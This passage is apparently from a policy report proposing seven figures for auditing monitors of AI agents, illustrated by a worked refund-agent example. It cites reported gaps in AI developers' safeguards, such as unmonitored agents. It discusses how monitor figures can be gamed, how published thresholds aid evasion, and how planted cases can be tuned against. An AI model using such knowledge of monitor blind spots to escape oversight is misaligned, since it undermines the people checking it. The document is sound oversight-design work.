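Anthropic's August report also disclosed problems with the company's safeguards, including activity that was not monitored and so could raise no exceptions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among the disclosures an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

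These cases and the older ones in banking suggest a minimum set of figures:

| Figure | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Exceptions raised, and the share of all activity that the monitor covers | Agents that run unmonitored; U.S. Bank's transfers for non-customers |
| Share of exceptions that people reviewed | U.S. Bank's review of fewer than 100 of 57,000 flagged customers |
| Precision | Drift alarms that engineers learn to ignore |
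| Age of the oldest unread exception, and the number closed unread | A backlog that someone clears in bulk |
| Log of threshold and rule changes, with reasons | U.S. Bank's cut from 1,500 alerts a month to 500 |
| Results of below-threshold tests | Suspicious activity just outside U.S. Bank's caps |
| Recall on planted test cases | A classifier that stops screening some traffic |

Coverage is the hardest figure to get right because measuring it requires a list of everything the monitor should see. A company can compile this list from records the monitoring team does not control, such as bills for computing time or the list of access keys issued to agents. If the bills show 40 agents and the monitor has received records from 37, the company needs to find the other three.

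A company should publish how it defines precision. It should report false positives where the flagged conduct was acceptable separately from those caused by bad data or rules, and leave exceptions that nobody investigated out of the precision calculation.

The change log should include the number of last month's exceptions that the new setting would have removed. Software calculates this number from old records, so it is harder to misstate than a reason for the change, such as the false one in U.S. Bank's minutes.

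An auditor can create a planted case by taking the record of a real session, replacing one harmless action with a forbidden one, and sending the record through the monitor. The agent has already finished its work, so it can't behave better for the auditor, though a monitor that is itself a language model might still detect something odd. Planted cases should go through every route that real records take to the monitor. If the classifier in Anthropic's report was failing to screen some of its traffic, a weekly planted case on that traffic would probably have exposed the gap within weeks.

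AI monitors complicate the second figure because a model may review most exceptions and pass only a few to people. The company should report three shares: exceptions that a person reviewed, exceptions that only a model reviewed, and exceptions that neither reviewed. Otherwise it could describe them all as "reviewed" and hide the model's error rate.

### A dashboard with every check running

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent answer customers and issue refunds. The agent takes 500,000 actions in November, and 12 automated checks screen all of them. At the end of December, the managers' dashboard for that month shows:

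| Dashboard item | November |
|---|---:|
| Checks running | 12 of 12 |
| Actions screened | 100% |
| Time the monitor was available | 99.98% |
| Exceptions open for more than 30 days | 0 |

Every item is accurate. But the checks flagged 10,000 actions, and the retailer's only reviewer has 150 hours to review them. At half an hour each, the reviewer reads 300, picked at random. The software closes any exception that nobody opens within 30 days, so none is ever overdue.

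With the seven figures, the same month looks like this:

| Figure | November |
|---|---|
| Exceptions raised | 10,000, from 500,000 actions, with full coverage |
| Reviewed by a person | 300 (3%) |
| Precision | 24 true exceptions among the 300 (8%) |
| Backlog | Oldest unread exception 30 days; 9,700 closed unread |
| Changes | November 9: limit for checking refunds raised from $100 to $200; reason, "too many alerts"; exceptions this would have removed in October, 4,000 |
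| Below-threshold test | None |
| Planted test cases | 50 planted, 45 flagged, 1 read by a person |

Because the reviewer chose exceptions at random, the retailer can estimate how many of the 9,700 unread exceptions are true. At a precision of 8%, the estimate is about 776. The 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 5% to 12%, which gives a range of roughly 530 to 1,130 true exceptions.

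The planted cases lead to the same conclusion. The software flagged 45 of the 50, a recall of 90%, but because staff read only 3% of exceptions, just one case reached a person. The retailer could truthfully advertise that its monitor detects 90% of bad actions, even though its staff learn of only 2%. Planted cases should therefore count as caught only when a person or an automatic safeguard has acted on them. With 50 cases, the software's recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

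The November change took thousands of refunds between $100 and $200 out of the checks. The retailer may have been right to stop checking them, but it has no evidence either way because nobody has sampled them.

Reading all 10,000 exceptions would take 5,000 hours, or about 33 full-time reviewers, and the retailer would be foolish to hire them before repairing its checks. If the checks blocked bad refunds automatically, reviewing a random 3% of exceptions might be enough to measure how often the checks were mistaken. In this example the checks only list exceptions, so the refunds were still paid.

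### Can a company game the figures?

Any single figure is easy to improve. The retailer could raise its thresholds until the checks flag only the 1,000 most suspicious actions, which would increase the share of exceptions reviewed from 3% to 30%. If those 1,000 exceptions contained 30% of all the bad actions, precision would rise from 8% to about 27%, and the reviewer would find about 80 true exceptions instead of 24.

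That is an improvement, because the reviewer now spends the time on better leads. But more than 500 bad actions that the old thresholds flagged would disappear from the records. The planted cases would show this as a fall in the software's recall from 90% to about 30%, and a below-threshold test would also reveal the missed actions. A company should have to report the figures together, because some improve when it flags less and others get worse.

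A person has to look for other tricks. A reviewer could open all 10,000 exceptions in 150 hours by spending 54 seconds on each, so an auditor should ask for review times and recheck some of the closed cases. A company could also plant only obvious cases, so the auditor should write them. The auditor should also keep the cases secret and replace them often, because developers who know them can tune the monitor to catch them. A determined company could probably still mislead an auditor for a while, but it would have to falsify several sets of records that ought to agree, which is riskier than choosing a flattering percentage.

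### Does disclosure help people evade the checks?

Publishing the details of monitoring controls can help people evade them. A customer who learned that a retailer doesn't review refunds below $200 could ask for $190 several times. Thresholds, rule texts and recall for each kind of misconduct should therefore stay out of public documents.

Totals reveal much less, but publishing them still carries some risk. If the retailer published its 3% review rate, a dishonest customer would know that a flagged refund had a 97% chance of going unread. The companies with the worst monitoring therefore have the strongest security argument for keeping their figures secret, but they also most need someone to check on them.

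Confidential reporting to an auditor answers most of this objection. The auditor would receive all seven figures and the underlying records, while the public would get the auditor's opinion and whichever totals are safe to release. Old totals could be released once the company had fixed the weakness they revealed. As in METR's redaction terms, the auditor should be free to announce that a company refused to supply a figure, or that the opinion depends on evidence the company has withheld from the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried a statement of this kind, so those companies have already accepted something similar.

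A company can also protect itself by withholding information from its overseer, as U.S. Bank did when it hid the reason for its alert caps from its regulator. An auditor needs to be able to query the raw records, talk to reviewers without their managers present, and ask how the company set each threshold.

The auditor's independence is a harder problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike METR, those supervisors have the legal power to impose penalties.

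Gyges is right about authority. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which is some evidence that its closeness to the company hasn't stopped it from criticizing, but one frank review doesn't guarantee that the next will be frank. The accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor. Companies also hire the auditors of their financial accounts, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the auditors.

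An auditor needs less authority to check the seven figures than to decide whether a model is safe to release. An auditor can discover that a company read 300 exceptions out of 10,000 without having the power to stop a release. The work doesn't need a large staff either, since rechecking 60 closed exceptions at half an hour each takes 30 hours. But the auditor does need a contract that the company can't end early because it dislikes a finding, and a way to report directly to the independent board committee that the accord describes.

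### What small deployers could afford

A clinic that uses an AI assistant to book appointments has no monitoring team and can't pay an auditor to design test cases, but it has far fewer exceptions. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month and the monitor flags 2% of them, someone has to read 40, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. The clinic can use the same list it works through to report how many flagged conversations it received, how many it read and how old the oldest is.

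A monthly precision figure would mean little with only 40 cases. If 4 of the 40 are true exceptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. With 48 out of 480 over a year, the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%, so an annual figure is more useful and less work.

The provider should pay for the expensive tests, because hundreds of clinics may use the same assistant with the same monitor, and the provider can run one set of planted cases and one below-threshold test for all of them. The AI Act already divides the work this way for high-risk systems, since Article 72 makes the provider responsible for analysing performance and allows deployers to supply the data.

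The provider's results apply only to the settings it tested. A clinic that turns off a check or raises a threshold is running a different monitor, and nobody has measured its recall. The clinic should log each change and tell the provider, which could then test the most common settings separately. The software could write the log automatically, which would leave the clinic with almost no extra work.
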